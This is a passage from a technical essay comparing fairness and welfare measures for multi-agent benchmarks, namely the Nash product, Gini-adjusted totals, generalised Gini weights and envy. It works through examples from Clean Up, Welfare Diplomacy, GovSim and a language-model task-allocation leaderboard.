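where $\mu$ is each agent's expected return and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its return in one episode. The constant $c_N$ is about 0.56 for two agents, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes, and a group of ten needs about seven times as many as a pair to get the error equally small.

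A benchmark will therefore tend to favour small groups over large ones, and steady agents over erratic ones, even if every agent has the same expected return. The bias matters less when one agent is clearly the worst off, because that agent then comes last regardless of chance. Repeating the whole test and averaging the minimums doesn't remove the bias, since the error tends to go in the same direction each time. Mohamed and colleagues averaged Clean Up returns over the last 20,000 steps of each training run, or about 20 episodes, so their minimums are probably a little low.

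A designer can reduce the problem by using half of the episodes to find the worst-off agent and the other half to measure its return. In the example above, this gives 5 on average, whatever the number of agents. If the agents really differ, the designer will sometimes pick the wrong one from the first half, and the estimate will then be slightly too high. Taking the minimum in each episode and averaging afterwards also avoids the bias, but it measures the expected lowest return in a single episode. It therefore gives the agents no credit for taking turns.

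## The case for the Nash product

The Nash product is a compromise between the total and the minimum. Every agent's return affects it, but an extra apple raises it more when the apple goes to an agent that has few.

### Four conditions on a bargain

The idea comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who would both gain from an agreement but prefer different ones. If they fail to agree, each gets a fallback payoff, and the pair of fallbacks is the disagreement point. They can also agree to let a lottery decide between two outcomes. Nash looks for a rule that picks one outcome in every such problem, and requires four things of it:

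1. No other possible outcome is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
2. If the two people are in identical positions, they get equal payoffs.
3. Changing the units or the zero point of one person's payoffs makes no difference to which outcome the rule picks.
4. Taking away outcomes that the rule did not pick makes no difference either.

The only rule that satisfies all four picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point, $(x_1 - d_1)(x_2 - d_2)$.

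The proof starts with the outcome that has the largest product and uses the third condition to rescale both people's payoffs so that the fallbacks are 0 and this outcome is worth 1 to each. No possible outcome then has payoffs adding up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery giving it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1, which is the largest possible. In a larger problem where every pair of payoffs adding up to 2 or less is possible, the two people's positions are identical, so the first two conditions require the rule to pick (1, 1). Removing the extra outcomes restores the original problem, and by the fourth condition the rule still picks (1, 1).

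The fourth condition is the most disputed. Suppose two people divide 10 and get nothing if they disagree. The product is largest at 5 each, and this stays true if the second person can take no more than 5. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each person could have got. With that limit, those amounts are 10 and 5, so the second person gets 3.33. The fourth condition is convenient for a benchmark because a designer who uses the product only needs to know what the agents earned, not the most each could have earned.

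Nash's theorem identifies only the best outcome, but a benchmark has to rank groups that mostly fall well short of it. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura gave axioms for ranking social states by the product of people's gains, measured from a state that would be among the worst for everyone. Computer scientists have since applied the product to software agents. *Nash Social Welfare in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, by Ramezani and Endriss, uses it as a criterion for dividing resources because it combines efficiency with fairness. The paper also shows that finding the division with the highest product is NP-hard for several ways of describing agents' preferences, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A benchmark can easily compute the product from a list of returns, but finding the highest attainable product for comparison may be hard.

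A theory of bargaining also isn't necessarily a theory of fairness. Suppose two agents are dividing 10, and without an agreement the first would get 6 and the second nothing. The product of their gains is largest when the first gets 8 and the second 2. If gains are instead measured from zero, the product is largest at 5 each, which the first agent would refuse. Measuring gains from what each agent would get without an agreement therefore builds the agents' existing advantages into the score.

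### Percentages and units

Raising any agent's gain by 10 per cent raises the product by 10 per cent. In group S from the first example, with returns of 50, 50, 50 and 1, doubling the poorest agent's return from 1 to 2 raises the product as much as doubling a richer agent's from 50 to 100. If the poorest agent gained one apple and a richer one lost 25, the product would stay the same, the total would fall by 24, and the minimum would rise from 1 to 2. The minimum would rise just as much if all three richer agents lost 25 each.

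Nash welfare protects the poorest agent much less than the minimum does. It ranks group Q (30, 25, 20 and 15) above S, but the two would tie if S's poorest agent had 1.8 apples instead of 1. If that agent had 2 apples, S would rank higher, even though each of its other three agents would have 25 times as many.

Percentages also explain why units don't matter. To compare two groups with returns $x_i$ and $y_i$, counted from zero, it is enough to look at the ratio of their products:

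$$\frac{\prod_i x_i}{\prod_i y_i} = \prod_i \frac{x_i}{y_i}$$

Multiplying one agent's units by ten multiplies the top and bottom of one of these fractions by ten, so the ratio stays the same. If the reference point isn't zero, the designer has to convert it to the new units too. The next table shows what happens when the fourth agent in each of the three example groups earns 10 points per apple instead of 1.

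| Group | Returns | Total | Minimum | Product | Gini-adjusted total | Largest gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 50, 50, 50, 10 | 160 | 10 | 1,250,000 | **130** | **40** |
| Q | 30, 25, 20, 150 | **225** | **20** | **2,250,000** | 126.25 | 130 |
| R | 16, 16, 16, 160 | 208 | 16 | 655,360 | 100 | 144 |

Each agent eats the same number of apples as before, but the winner changes from S to Q under the total, from R to Q under the minimum, and from R to S under the largest gap. The Gini-adjusted total still ranks S first, though it would switch to Q at 20 points per apple. The products are all ten times as large as before, so their order is the same.

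Mohamed and colleagues ran a version of Clean Up in which two of the five agents earned 2 per apple and the others earned 1. Suppose two agents, one of each kind, split 30 apples. Their total return is highest if the agent with the higher reward gets all 30. The minimum is highest if that agent gets 10 and the other gets 20, so that both earn 20. The product is highest if each gets 15, and then neither would want to swap shares. In the experiment, agents with the higher reward ate about as many apples as the others under every training method, so they ended with about twice the return.

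The same study's results for seven-agent Clean Up groups illustrate the compromise. The Nash scores use the study's smoothed formula, which adds 1 to each return.

| Group | Total | Minimum | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents get nothing | **2,609** | 0 | 80.1 |
| Two agents do 86% of the cleaning and get 5% of the apples | 1,953 | 34.2 | **198.5** |
| The two poorest do 34% of the cleaning and get 24% of the apples | 1,069 | **116.3** | 151.1 |

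The Nash score ranks the middle group first. It heavily penalises the group that left two agents with nothing, but it doesn't require the near-equality of the last group, which harvested little more than half as many apples as the middle one. Someone who cares mainly about the cleaners will still object, because two agents in the winning group did most of the work and got very little in return.

The product also takes fewer episodes to estimate accurately than the minimum does. In the earlier example, each agent gets 0 or 10 with equal probability, so the correct answer is 5. With ten agents and four episodes, the geometric mean of the agents' average returns is 2.6 on average, against 1.4 for the minimum. After 80 episodes, they are 4.97 and 4.14. Both estimates are too low, but one unlucky agent affects the geometric mean less.

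### Welfare Diplomacy

The main benchmark built around the product is *Welfare Diplomacy*, a version of the board game Diplomacy. In the standard game, seven players command armies and fleets and compete for 34 supply centres. The first player to hold 18 centres wins, so the players can't all gain at once. The new version runs for a fixed number of years and has no winner. After each winter, a player receives one point for every supply centre it holds beyond the number of military units it keeps. A player with five centres gets five points if it has no units and none if it has five. Disarming therefore earns points, but it leaves a player's centres open to attack.

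The benchmark puts copies of one language model in all seven seats. It divides each player's points by the number of years, multiplies the seven results together and takes the seventh root. The reference point is zero, the score of a player that stays fully armed throughout. For comparison, the researchers wrote a policy in which Italy peacefully takes four centres, the other players take five each, and everyone disbands all their units in the first winter. This policy scores about 4.84.

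The game shows an advantage of the product over the total. Once the players hold all 34 centres and have disbanded every unit, the total is 34 points a year however they divided the centres. If one player had conquered the entire board before disbanding its army, the total for that year would be the same as under a peaceful division, but the product would be zero because the other players would score nothing.

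The models date from 2023, so the results are dated. GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest, and larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 beat a policy that chose its moves at random, but many of the others did not. Each model played only five games. GPT-4's players typically took unclaimed centres, proposed non-aggression pacts and soon began to disband their units. They rarely argued over who should get which centre, so their high scores are little evidence of skill at hard bargaining. In a separate test, scores tended to rise with the number of message rounds.

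A high score in these games could also mean that the players were defenceless but nobody attacked them. The researchers wanted outcomes that were good for the group and also stable, meaning that no player had a strong incentive to attack. In a simplified version of the game, they proved that early disarmament can be stable and that disarming earlier is better for everyone. But it is stable only because the other players would retaliate by seizing an attacker's centres. If nobody attacks, groups that could retaliate and groups that could not get the same score under the product, and under any other rule that uses only the returns.

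They therefore added a separate test of exploitability, which measures how much more an exploiter earns than it would have by playing normally. The exploiter begins by playing like the peaceful GPT-4 agent, then switches to a policy trained to conquer territory once the other players are down to ten units or three years have passed. It goes back to disarming and collecting points when it holds more than ten centres or two years remain.

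A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The language models often failed to defend themselves, and they kept disarming next to an aggressive neighbour and attributing peaceful motives to exploiters long after the attacks had begun. Measured exploitability was lower with two exploiters, but the victims were no safer. The two exploiters took more of the map in total, but they had to split it, and the test counts only the gain of the less successful one. The exploiters also followed a fixed strategy, so a model that withstood it could still be vulnerable to a better one.

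### Where to count from

Points in Welfare Diplomacy can't be negative, because a player that loses centres has to remove units too, so zero works as a reference point. In other games it can give absurd results. *GT-HarmBench* uses payoffs between −10 and 10, so if it measured from zero, two losses of 5 would multiply to 25, the same as two gains of 5. It instead measures from each player's lowest payoff in the game, so adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs doesn't change the product.

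Using the product instead of the total changes the ranking of outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0. The products are 9 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for exploitation. The totals are 6, 2 and 5. Exploitation is nearly as good as cooperation under the total, but it is the worst outcome under the product because the victim gets nothing.

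But measuring gains from the lowest payoff can make the ranking depend on an outcome that never happens, such as a crash in the game of Chicken. Suppose the players get 3 each if both give way, and 1 and 6 if only one does. If a crash is worth 0 to each, the products are 9 and 6, so mutual cooperation ranks first. If a crash is worth −10 to each, the products are 169 and 176, so the unequal outcome ranks first.

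The reason is that a lower reference point makes the same increase in return a smaller percentage of an agent's gain. An agent that goes from 1 to 2 doubles its gain if the reference point is 0, but adds less than 1 per cent if it is −1,000. With a reference point that low, an extra apple raises every agent's gain by almost the same percentage, so the product ranks groups much as the total does. Adding 20 to every return in the first example is equivalent to lowering the reference point by 20. Group S's returns become 70, 70, 70 and 21, with a geometric mean of 51.8, while Q scores 42.1 and R scores 36. S replaces Q as the Nash winner, although the agents have done nothing differently. Any constant above about 1.06 is enough for S to overtake Q.

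The natural way to avoid an arbitrary number is to use what the agents would get without an agreement, as Nash did. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma et al., 2026) calculates this. In its games, the parties make binding commitments that help or harm one another's goals, and a "no negotiation" baseline records what each party gets if everyone chooses alone. The benchmark adds the gains over this baseline instead of multiplying them. Adding has the advantage of still working when negotiation leaves some parties worse off. In five games built from climate position papers, one negotiating method lowered the total by 83 points compared with not negotiating.

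Benac and colleagues do use the product in a separate calculation of the best outcome for the whole group. There they only consider outcomes that give every party a payoff at least slightly above zero, because the calculation uses logarithms, which are undefined for zero and negative numbers. Unlike a constant added to the returns, this floor leaves the payoffs unchanged and rules out any outcome in which a party breaks even or loses. In a game where most goals harm most parties, there may be no outcome left to choose.

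### Escape Room under the product

When a group of five escapes in the best way, the three agents at the lever get −1 each and the two that leave get 10 each. A designer might measure gains from −1 so that none is negative in this outcome. The three agents at the lever then have gains of 0, so the group scores 0. If nobody does anything, every agent has a gain of 1, so the group scores 1. The product then ranks doing nothing above escaping, as the minimum does.

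Mohamed and colleagues count from −5, which is what an agent would get if it pulled the lever at all five steps of an episode and never left. With the extra 1 from their smoothed formula, the escape scores

$$(5^3 \times 16^2)^{1/5} - 1 = 6.96$$

and doing nothing scores 5.00. The table also includes the agents that kept a ledger of past returns and shared the lever, and an ideal group that takes perfect turns.

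| Group of five | Total | Minimum | Product counted from −1 (fifth root) | Smoothed formula with constant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pulls the lever | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.00 |
| The same three agents always pull | 17 | −1 | 0 | 6.96 |
| Agents with a ledger share the lever | 13.08 | 1.27 | between 2.3 and 3.6 | 7.50 |
| Perfect turns | 17 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 8.40 |

The scores in the last column follow an order that many people would accept. Escaping is better than doing nothing, sharing the lever is better than fixed roles, and taking perfect turns is best. Neither the total nor the minimum gives this order, because the total ranks fixed roles above the group with the ledger and the minimum ranks fixed roles below doing nothing.

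But the ranking depends on the constant. Without the extra 1, a product measured from any baseline above about −1.31 would still rank doing nothing above the escape with fixed roles. The rules of the game give some justification for the constant 5, but it comes from the length of an episode. If episodes could last 100 steps, the same reasoning would suggest a constant of 100, and the product would behave almost like the total.

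### When an agent gets nothing

The most common objection to the product is that a single zero makes the whole product zero. *Welfare Diplomacy* calls it desirable for a welfare function to rise whenever some players do better and none do worse. The product does so only when every player's gain is positive. The Clean Up group with the highest total in the earlier table has a strict product of zero, so it ties with a group that never harvested an apple, as it also does under the minimum.

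One reply is to take the root of the product, as most benchmarks do. This softens the penalty when an agent gets very little. Suppose Italy gets 0.01 points a year in Welfare Diplomacy instead of 4, while the other six players still get 5. The raw product falls by a factor of 400, but the seventh root only falls from 4.84 to 2.06. If Italy got exactly zero, the root would still be zero. Taking the root doesn't change how groups rank in a single game, but it makes averages over several games more sensible, because a few very successful games no longer dominate them.

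Smoothing handles exact zeros, and even Welfare Diplomacy used a small smoothing constant to separate near-zero scores in one experiment. But the constant then determines how much a zero lowers the score. The next table applies the smoothed formula to the average returns of two of the seven-agent groups. The first column differs slightly from the study's own scores when the constant is 1, because the study scores each training run separately and then averages the results.

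| Constant added to each return | Two agents get nothing (2,609 apples) | Work and apples more evenly shared (1,069 apples) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 | **152** |
| 1 | 86 | **152** |
| 10 | **160** | 152 |

The group that shares gets almost the same score whichever constant the designer picks. Changing the constant moves the other group from far behind to slightly ahead, even though two of its agents have nothing in every case.

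Smoothing also removes the independence from units that made the product attractive. With 1 added to each return, group Q only just beats group S. If the third agent in both groups earned 10 points per apple instead of 1, S would win by 39.2 to 39.1. Under the strict product, this rescaling would not change Q's percentage lead. The added constant is worth 1 apple for one agent and a tenth of an apple for another, so the designer still has to decide whether those amounts are comparable.

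Negative returns need a further adjustment. The smoothed formula counts any return that is still negative as zero, so an agent that has lost 500 points counts the same as one that has earned nothing. This produces strange rankings in Commons Harvest, where agents fine one another. One training method scored 15.0 on the Nash measure despite an average total return of −1,604 and an average lowest return of −522. Another harvested 657 apples, nearly all of which went to one agent, and scored 5.6. The first method's huge losses probably came from a few of the eight training runs, and their size doesn't affect the score. Mohamed and colleagues also found that agents that took no account of the others had the highest Nash score in this game, at 42.0. They therefore always read the Nash score alongside the total and the minimum.

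A designer who doesn't want to add a constant could first compare how many agents gained anything, and then compare the product of those agents' gains. The Clean Up group with two empty-handed agents would then rank above a group that harvested nothing. The ranking still doesn't depend on units if the same agents gain in both groups. If different agents gain, it can, because changing the units of an agent who gains in only one group changes only that group's product. This method would also rank a group in which all seven agents get one apple each above one in which six get 500 each and the seventh gets none.

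## The case for adjusting the total by the Gini coefficient

The Gini-adjusted total multiplies two numbers that many people already know how to read. In the first example, the scores of groups S, Q and R are 151 × 0.757, 90 × 0.861 and 64 × 1, so a reader can see that S had the highest output and R the most equal shares. A reader can't tell from S's geometric mean of 18.8 whether the group harvested too little or shared too unequally.

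Economists have long used the same formula for countries. Sen (1976), in *Real National Income*, multiplied average income by one minus the Gini coefficient, which lowers the figure for a country where a few people have most of the income. The result is still an amount of income or, in a benchmark, a number of apples. By this measure, S's harvest counts the same as 114.25 apples divided equally.

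### Equality alone and equality times output

Perolat and colleagues kept equality separate from the total because they thought no single number could adequately track a group with mixed motives. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also keeps the two separate in GovSim, a benchmark in which five language-model agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In one version, the agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. Each agent could therefore take 10 tons a month without depleting the stock.

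Equality alone is a poor measure of success in GovSim. Agents running on Claude 3 Haiku used up the resource in the first month of every run but shared it evenly, so they got 20 units each and an equality score of 91.0 per cent. Claude 3 Opus agents scored almost the same on equality, 91.4 per cent, but got 58.5 units each. Multiplying average gain by average equality gives 18.2 for Haiku and 53.5 for Opus. The product also combines losses in gain and equality into one number. When Piatti and colleagues put a selfish newcomer among four GPT-4o agents, average gain fell from 66.0 to 34.8 units and equality from 94.4 to 71.7 per cent, which lowers the product from 62.3 to 25.0.

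Researchers working on Clean Up and Harvest used the product in 2018 to correct for a flaw in the total. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that some groups of five in Harvest got very high totals because one agent never learned to collect apples, which left fewer agents to strip the orchard. The researchers excluded those runs from their main results and, as an alternative, multiplied every total by $1-G$. Their own training method did better than the others under both approaches.

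The adjustment only partly fixes the fault. If one agent in five gets nothing and the other four get equal amounts, the Gini coefficient is 0.2 and the group's adjusted score is 80 per cent of its total. The group still outscores five equal agents if it harvests over 25 per cent more than they do.

### What the product rewards

To see how much each agent counts, sort the returns from lowest to highest and write $x_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th. In the sum of the gaps between all pairs, this return has a plus sign for each of the $i-1$ agents below it and a minus sign for each of the $N-i$ agents above it. The gaps therefore add up to $\sum_i (2i-N-1)\,x_{(i)}$. The total times the Gini coefficient is this sum divided by $N$, so

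$$T(1-G) = \sum_i x_{(i)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (2i-N-1)\,x_{(i)} = \sum_i \frac{2N-2i+1}{N}\,x_{(i)}$$

With four agents, this gives the weights from the first example, and S again scores 1.75 × 1 + 2.25 × 50 = 114.25.

*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains the adjustment more intuitively. The book takes the lower income of two randomly picked people, averages it over all possible picks, and calls the result the Sen mean. The Gini coefficient is the percentage by which the Sen mean falls short of the ordinary mean. The Gini-adjusted total is $N$ times the Sen mean, so it lies between the total, which comes from picking one agent at a time, and the minimum, which comes from looking at all of them.

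This reading also explains why the score is less noisy than the minimum. Bad luck affects the score only through pairs of agents, so adding agents hardly increases the error. In the earlier example with ten agents, where the correct answer is 5, the Gini-adjusted total averages 3.8 per agent after four episodes, compared with 2.6 for the geometric mean and 1.4 for the minimum. After 80 episodes, the geometric mean is more accurate, at 4.97 compared with 4.7 for the Gini-adjusted total.

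The weights always add up to $N$, so adding a constant to every return raises every group's score by the same amount. The designer needs no reference point, whereas under Nash welfare a constant of 20 was enough to put S ahead of Q. The benefit is clear in Escape Room with five agents:

| Group of five | Total | Minimum | Gini-adjusted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pulls the lever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
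| The same three agents always pull | 17 | −1 | 3.8 |
| Agents with a ledger share the lever | 13.08 | 1.27 | between 7.7 and 11.7 |
| Perfect turns | 17 | 3.4 | 17 |

This is the order that the smoothed Nash formula gave, but here it doesn't depend on a constant that somebody had to choose.

However, the weights depend only on an agent's rank, not on how far behind it is. In group S, giving the poorest agent one more apple makes up for taking 1.4 from a richer one, compared with 25 under Nash welfare. An agent with nothing therefore lowers the group's score fairly little. In the seven-agent Clean Up results of Mohamed and colleagues, the group that left two agents with no apples has a Gini-adjusted total of at least about 1,750. The group with the highest Nash welfare has at most about 1,500, and the group that shared most evenly harvested only 1,069 apples in all. The Gini-adjusted total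 is therefore unsuitable for a benchmark whose score is meant to rule out leaving two agents with nothing.

Because the adjusted total weights payoffs by rank, an agent who gets the same payoff in two groups can also change which group scores higher. Suppose two of three agents get 10 and 20 in one group and 13 each in another, and the third agent gets the same in both. If the third agent gets nothing, the group with the equal pair scores higher, 17.3 to 16.7. If it gets 30, the group with the unequal pair scores higher, 46.7 to 44.7.

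### Rescaling the Gini coefficient

In *The AI Economist*, simulated agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins, while a planner sets taxes and shares out the revenue equally. The planner's score is productivity, the sum of the agents' coins, times equality, defined as

$$1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,G$$

The extra factor stretches the scale. Since $G$ can't exceed $(N-1)/N$ when nobody has a negative amount, $1-G$ never falls to zero, but the rescaled equality does when one agent has everything. The weights become

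$$\frac{2(N-i)}{N-1}$$

For four agents, the weights are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0. S scores 102, Q scores 73.3 and R scores 64, so their order doesn't change.

The rescaled formula gives the richest agent no weight, because it uses the poorer of two different agents picked at random, and the richest is never the poorer one. If one of the agents in S with 50 apples had 5,000 instead, the score would still be 102. Reducing the richest agent to the level of the next richest also leaves the score unchanged, so levelling down is penalised less than under the unadjusted Gini coefficient. With two agents the weights are 2 and 0, so the score is twice the minimum. In two-agent Escape Room, where one agent gets −1 and the other 10, the score is −2, and doing nothing ranks higher. The unadjusted Gini coefficient gives a score of 3.5.

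There is still a good reason to rescale the Gini coefficient. As *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out for its two-player game, a coefficient of 0.5 already means complete inequality. Without rescaling, the pair would still score half its total if one player took everything. In a group of four, if one agent took 100 apples and left none for the others, the group would score 25, more than the 20 scored by a group in which each agent gets 5 apples. Rescaling would reduce the unequal group's score to 0.

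Economists disagree about which version is better. Sethi (2023), in *Notes on the Gini Coefficient*, sets out the arguments for each and concludes that neither is uniquely correct. The rescaled version runs from 0 to 1 for groups of any size, while the usual version stays the same when two identical groups merge. Ray (2023) replies in *Notes on “Notes on the Gini Coefficient”* that the second property matters more. He finds it absurd to say that wealth is as unequal when one of two people has everything as when one person in a million does.

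Ray's argument matters for a benchmark that compares groups of different sizes. If two copies of S merge into a group of eight, the rescaled score per agent rises from 25.5 to 27.25, even though every agent has the same number of apples as before. Ray notes that the two coefficients always agree on which of two equal-sized groups is more unequal, but the resulting scores can disagree on which group is better once the designer multiplies by the total, as the group with one agent holding 100 apples shows.

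### Letting the designer pick the weights

Both formulas belong to a family that John Weymark (1981) described in *Generalized gini inequality indices*. A generalised Gini function sorts the agents' returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with larger weights for poorer agents. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, require every weight to be positive and smaller than the one before. Any such function rises with every Pareto improvement and doesn't depend on which agent receives which return. It also rises when a richer agent gives something to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two, as the Pigou–Dalton principle requires.

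The AI Economist's formula falls just outside this definition because its last weight is zero. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows zero weights and equal weights, so its wider definition includes that formula, the minimum and the average. The table shows how the winner changes with the weights, which add up to 4 in every row, apart from rounding.

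| Weights, from poorest to richest agent | S | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (the total) | **151** | 90 | 64 |
| 1.75, 1.25, 0.75, 0.25 (usual Gini coefficient) | **114.25** | 77.5 | 64 |
| 2, 1.33, 0.67, 0 (rescaled Gini coefficient) | **102** | 73.3 | 64 |
| 3.01, 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 (each four times the next) | 52.4 | **66.4** | 64 |
| 3.60, 0.36, 0.04, 0.004 (each ten times the next) | 23.6 | 62.2 | **64** |
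| 4, 0, 0, 0 (four times the minimum) | 4 | 60 | **64** |

*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the ranking approaches leximin as each weight becomes infinitely larger than the next. The two Gini formulas are much closer to the total.

*Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) offers another way to see why S is so hard to beat. Every function in the family is a weighted sum of running totals, which are the combined returns of the poorest agent, the poorest two, the poorest three, and so on. These totals are 1, 51, 101 and 151 for S, and 15, 35, 60 and 90 for Q. Q leads only on the first, so it can score higher only if the designer puts a great deal of weight on the poorest agent.

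A designer who finds four separate weights hard to justify could instead choose a single number, which is how many agents to pick at random before noting the lowest return. Economists call the resulting measures the S-Gini family. If the same agent can be picked more than once, S scores highest with up to three picks, Q with four or five, and R with six or more. *An Atkinson-Gini Family of Social Evaluation Functions* (Araar and Duclos, 2001) combines such rank weights with diminishing value for each person's income, so that both an agent's rank and the size of its return matter.

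The order of averaging matters for the whole family, as it does for the minimum. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for averaging each return first and then applying the weights.

### The Social Welfare Function Leaderboard

Shi and colleagues used the product to rank 20 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, as managers. Each model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns tasks to 12 workers, which are smaller language models. The tasks are questions in mathematics or research, arranged in 63 sequences of 50. If a worker fails, the mayor can pass the task to another, so a run can take about 100 rounds. Shi and colleagues instruct the mayor to allocate tasks both fairly and efficiently.

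The score is equality times efficiency. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each worker has received. Efficiency is return on investment, which is the number of correct answers divided by their cost. A worker's cost is the length of its output divided by its processing speed. Shi and colleagues also tested four simple rules for handing out tasks.

| Who hands out the tasks | Equality | Return on investment | Score |
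|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | **36.46** |
| Rule: a few workers with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: a random worker | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: one of the six workers with the best returns so far | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

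DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 came second and third. The ranking was very different from the one on Arena, a leaderboard for general chat ability. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was only 25th on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tied for first there, came 13th and 19th here. Shi and colleagues found that many low scorers had relied more on the workers' test results, which the mayor sees at the start, than on how well the workers then did.

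Multiplying return on investment by equality was supposed to stop an allocator from scoring well on one goal alone. Yet a simple rule that mainly equalises task counts and an efficiency rule that only seeks returns both beat all 20 models, and choosing at random beat 15 of them. The efficiency rule has an equality of just 0.25, the same as if three workers split all the tasks equally and nine got none, but its return on investment is more than twice that of the best model. Because equality can't rise above 1 and return on investment has no such limit, a large enough return can make up for almost any inequality.

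Multiplying a model's average equality by its average return doesn't give its published score. Claude Sonnet 4's averages are 0.490 and 68.93, which multiply to 33.8, but its score is 27.98. This gap can arise when a benchmark multiplies equality by return within each run and then averages the results. For example, a model with an equality of 0.2 and a return of 100 in one run, then an equality of 0.8 and a return of 20 in another, scores 20 and 16, for an average of 18. Multiplying its average equality by its average return would give 30. The top places are also less certain than they look, because an appendix lists Claude Sonnet 4's score as 30.22, which would move it from fifth place to first.

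Still, looking at the two factors separately shows why a score changed. When the instructions threatened penalties for inequality, Claude Sonnet 4's equality rose from 0.480 to 0.704 and its return fell from 71.8 to 53.2, and its score rose by 3.3 points overall. Hunyuan-TurboS also became more equal and less efficient, but its score fell by 1.8 points, so the scores alone would have suggested that the two models reacted in opposite ways.

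This leaderboard measures equality in the distribution of tasks, not in the workers' welfare. Shi and colleagues treat tasks as opportunities to work because a worker earns a commission for each one, whether or not it succeeds. The efficiency factor measures the whole town's correct answers per unit of cost, not the workers' total earnings. The rank weights derived above therefore don't apply, and the score can't be read as a sum of the workers' returns that gives extra weight to the poorest.

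The AI Economist counts only coins in its product of equality and productivity, although its agents' utility also falls with the labour they do. Wei and colleagues apply the Gini coefficient to labour as well as rewards, so in Clean Up they separately measure how evenly the agents shared the cleaning.

### When returns are negative

The next table shows how a few of Clean Up's fines (50 for the target, 1 for the agent that fires) affect the Gini coefficient in a group of four.

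| What happened | Returns | Total | $G$ | $1-G$ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ate 20 apples, no fines | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Each ate 20 apples, one fine | −30, 19, 20, 20 | 29 | 1.30 | −0.30 | −8.75 |
| They ate 51 in all, one fine | −37, 12, 12, 13 | 0 | undefined | undefined | −37.5 |
| Each ate 20 apples, two fines | −30, −30, 19, 19 | −22 | −2.23 | 3.23 | −71 |

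After one fine, the Gini coefficient is well above its supposed maximum of 0.75, and the equality score is negative. If the returns add up to zero, the formula divides by zero. After two fines, the total is negative, so the coefficient is too, and the equality score is more than three times that of a group in which everyone has the same return.

Programmers often guard against dividing by zero. The code of Shi and colleagues sets the Gini coefficient to 0 when the total is 0, and *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a tiny amount to the average in the denominator. Both safeguards are harmless if nobody can have a negative score. But in the third row, either would give a product of 0, the same as for a group in which nobody ate or fined anyone.

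Ostasiewicz and Vernizzi (2017), in *Decomposition and Normalization of Absolute Differences*, compare the usual ways of handling negative incomes. Many researchers leave out people with negative incomes or count those incomes as zero. In the second row, leaving out the fined agent leaves a group with 59 apples and almost perfect equality. Counting its return as zero gives a Gini-adjusted total of 43.75, the same as if the agent had lost 20 instead of 50.

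Another remedy divides the gaps by the largest value they could have, given the group's combined gains and losses. This keeps the measure between 0 and 1, but sharing can then make a group look less equal. The measure is 0.57 for the second row. If two of the better-off agents gave the fined agent a total of 30 points, the returns could become 0, 0, 9 and 20, and the measure would rise to 0.79.

The last column avoids these problems by applying the rank weights directly to the returns, without dividing by the total. The same gift correctly raises that sum from −8.75 to 11.75. A designer whose agents can lose points can therefore keep the ranking, but the equality factor becomes meaningless. The main reason for choosing this score was to be able to read output and equality separately.

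## The case for measuring envy

Researchers use the word "envy" for two things. Return-gap envy is another agent's return minus one's own, so it compares numbers across agents. Swap envy is how much an agent would prefer another's outcome to its own, judged by its own reward function. If all agents get the same reward for the same events, the two amounts are equal. If the agents value things differently, one agent can be envious by the first measure and a different agent by the second.

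### Return gaps and inequity aversion

Return-gap envy comes from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which describes people who dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of $N$, a person with return $x_i$ has the utility

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j, 0)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the person minds being behind, and $\beta$ how much they mind being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these feelings envy and guilt. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, two people with returns of 20 and 12 would have utilities of 18 and 8.

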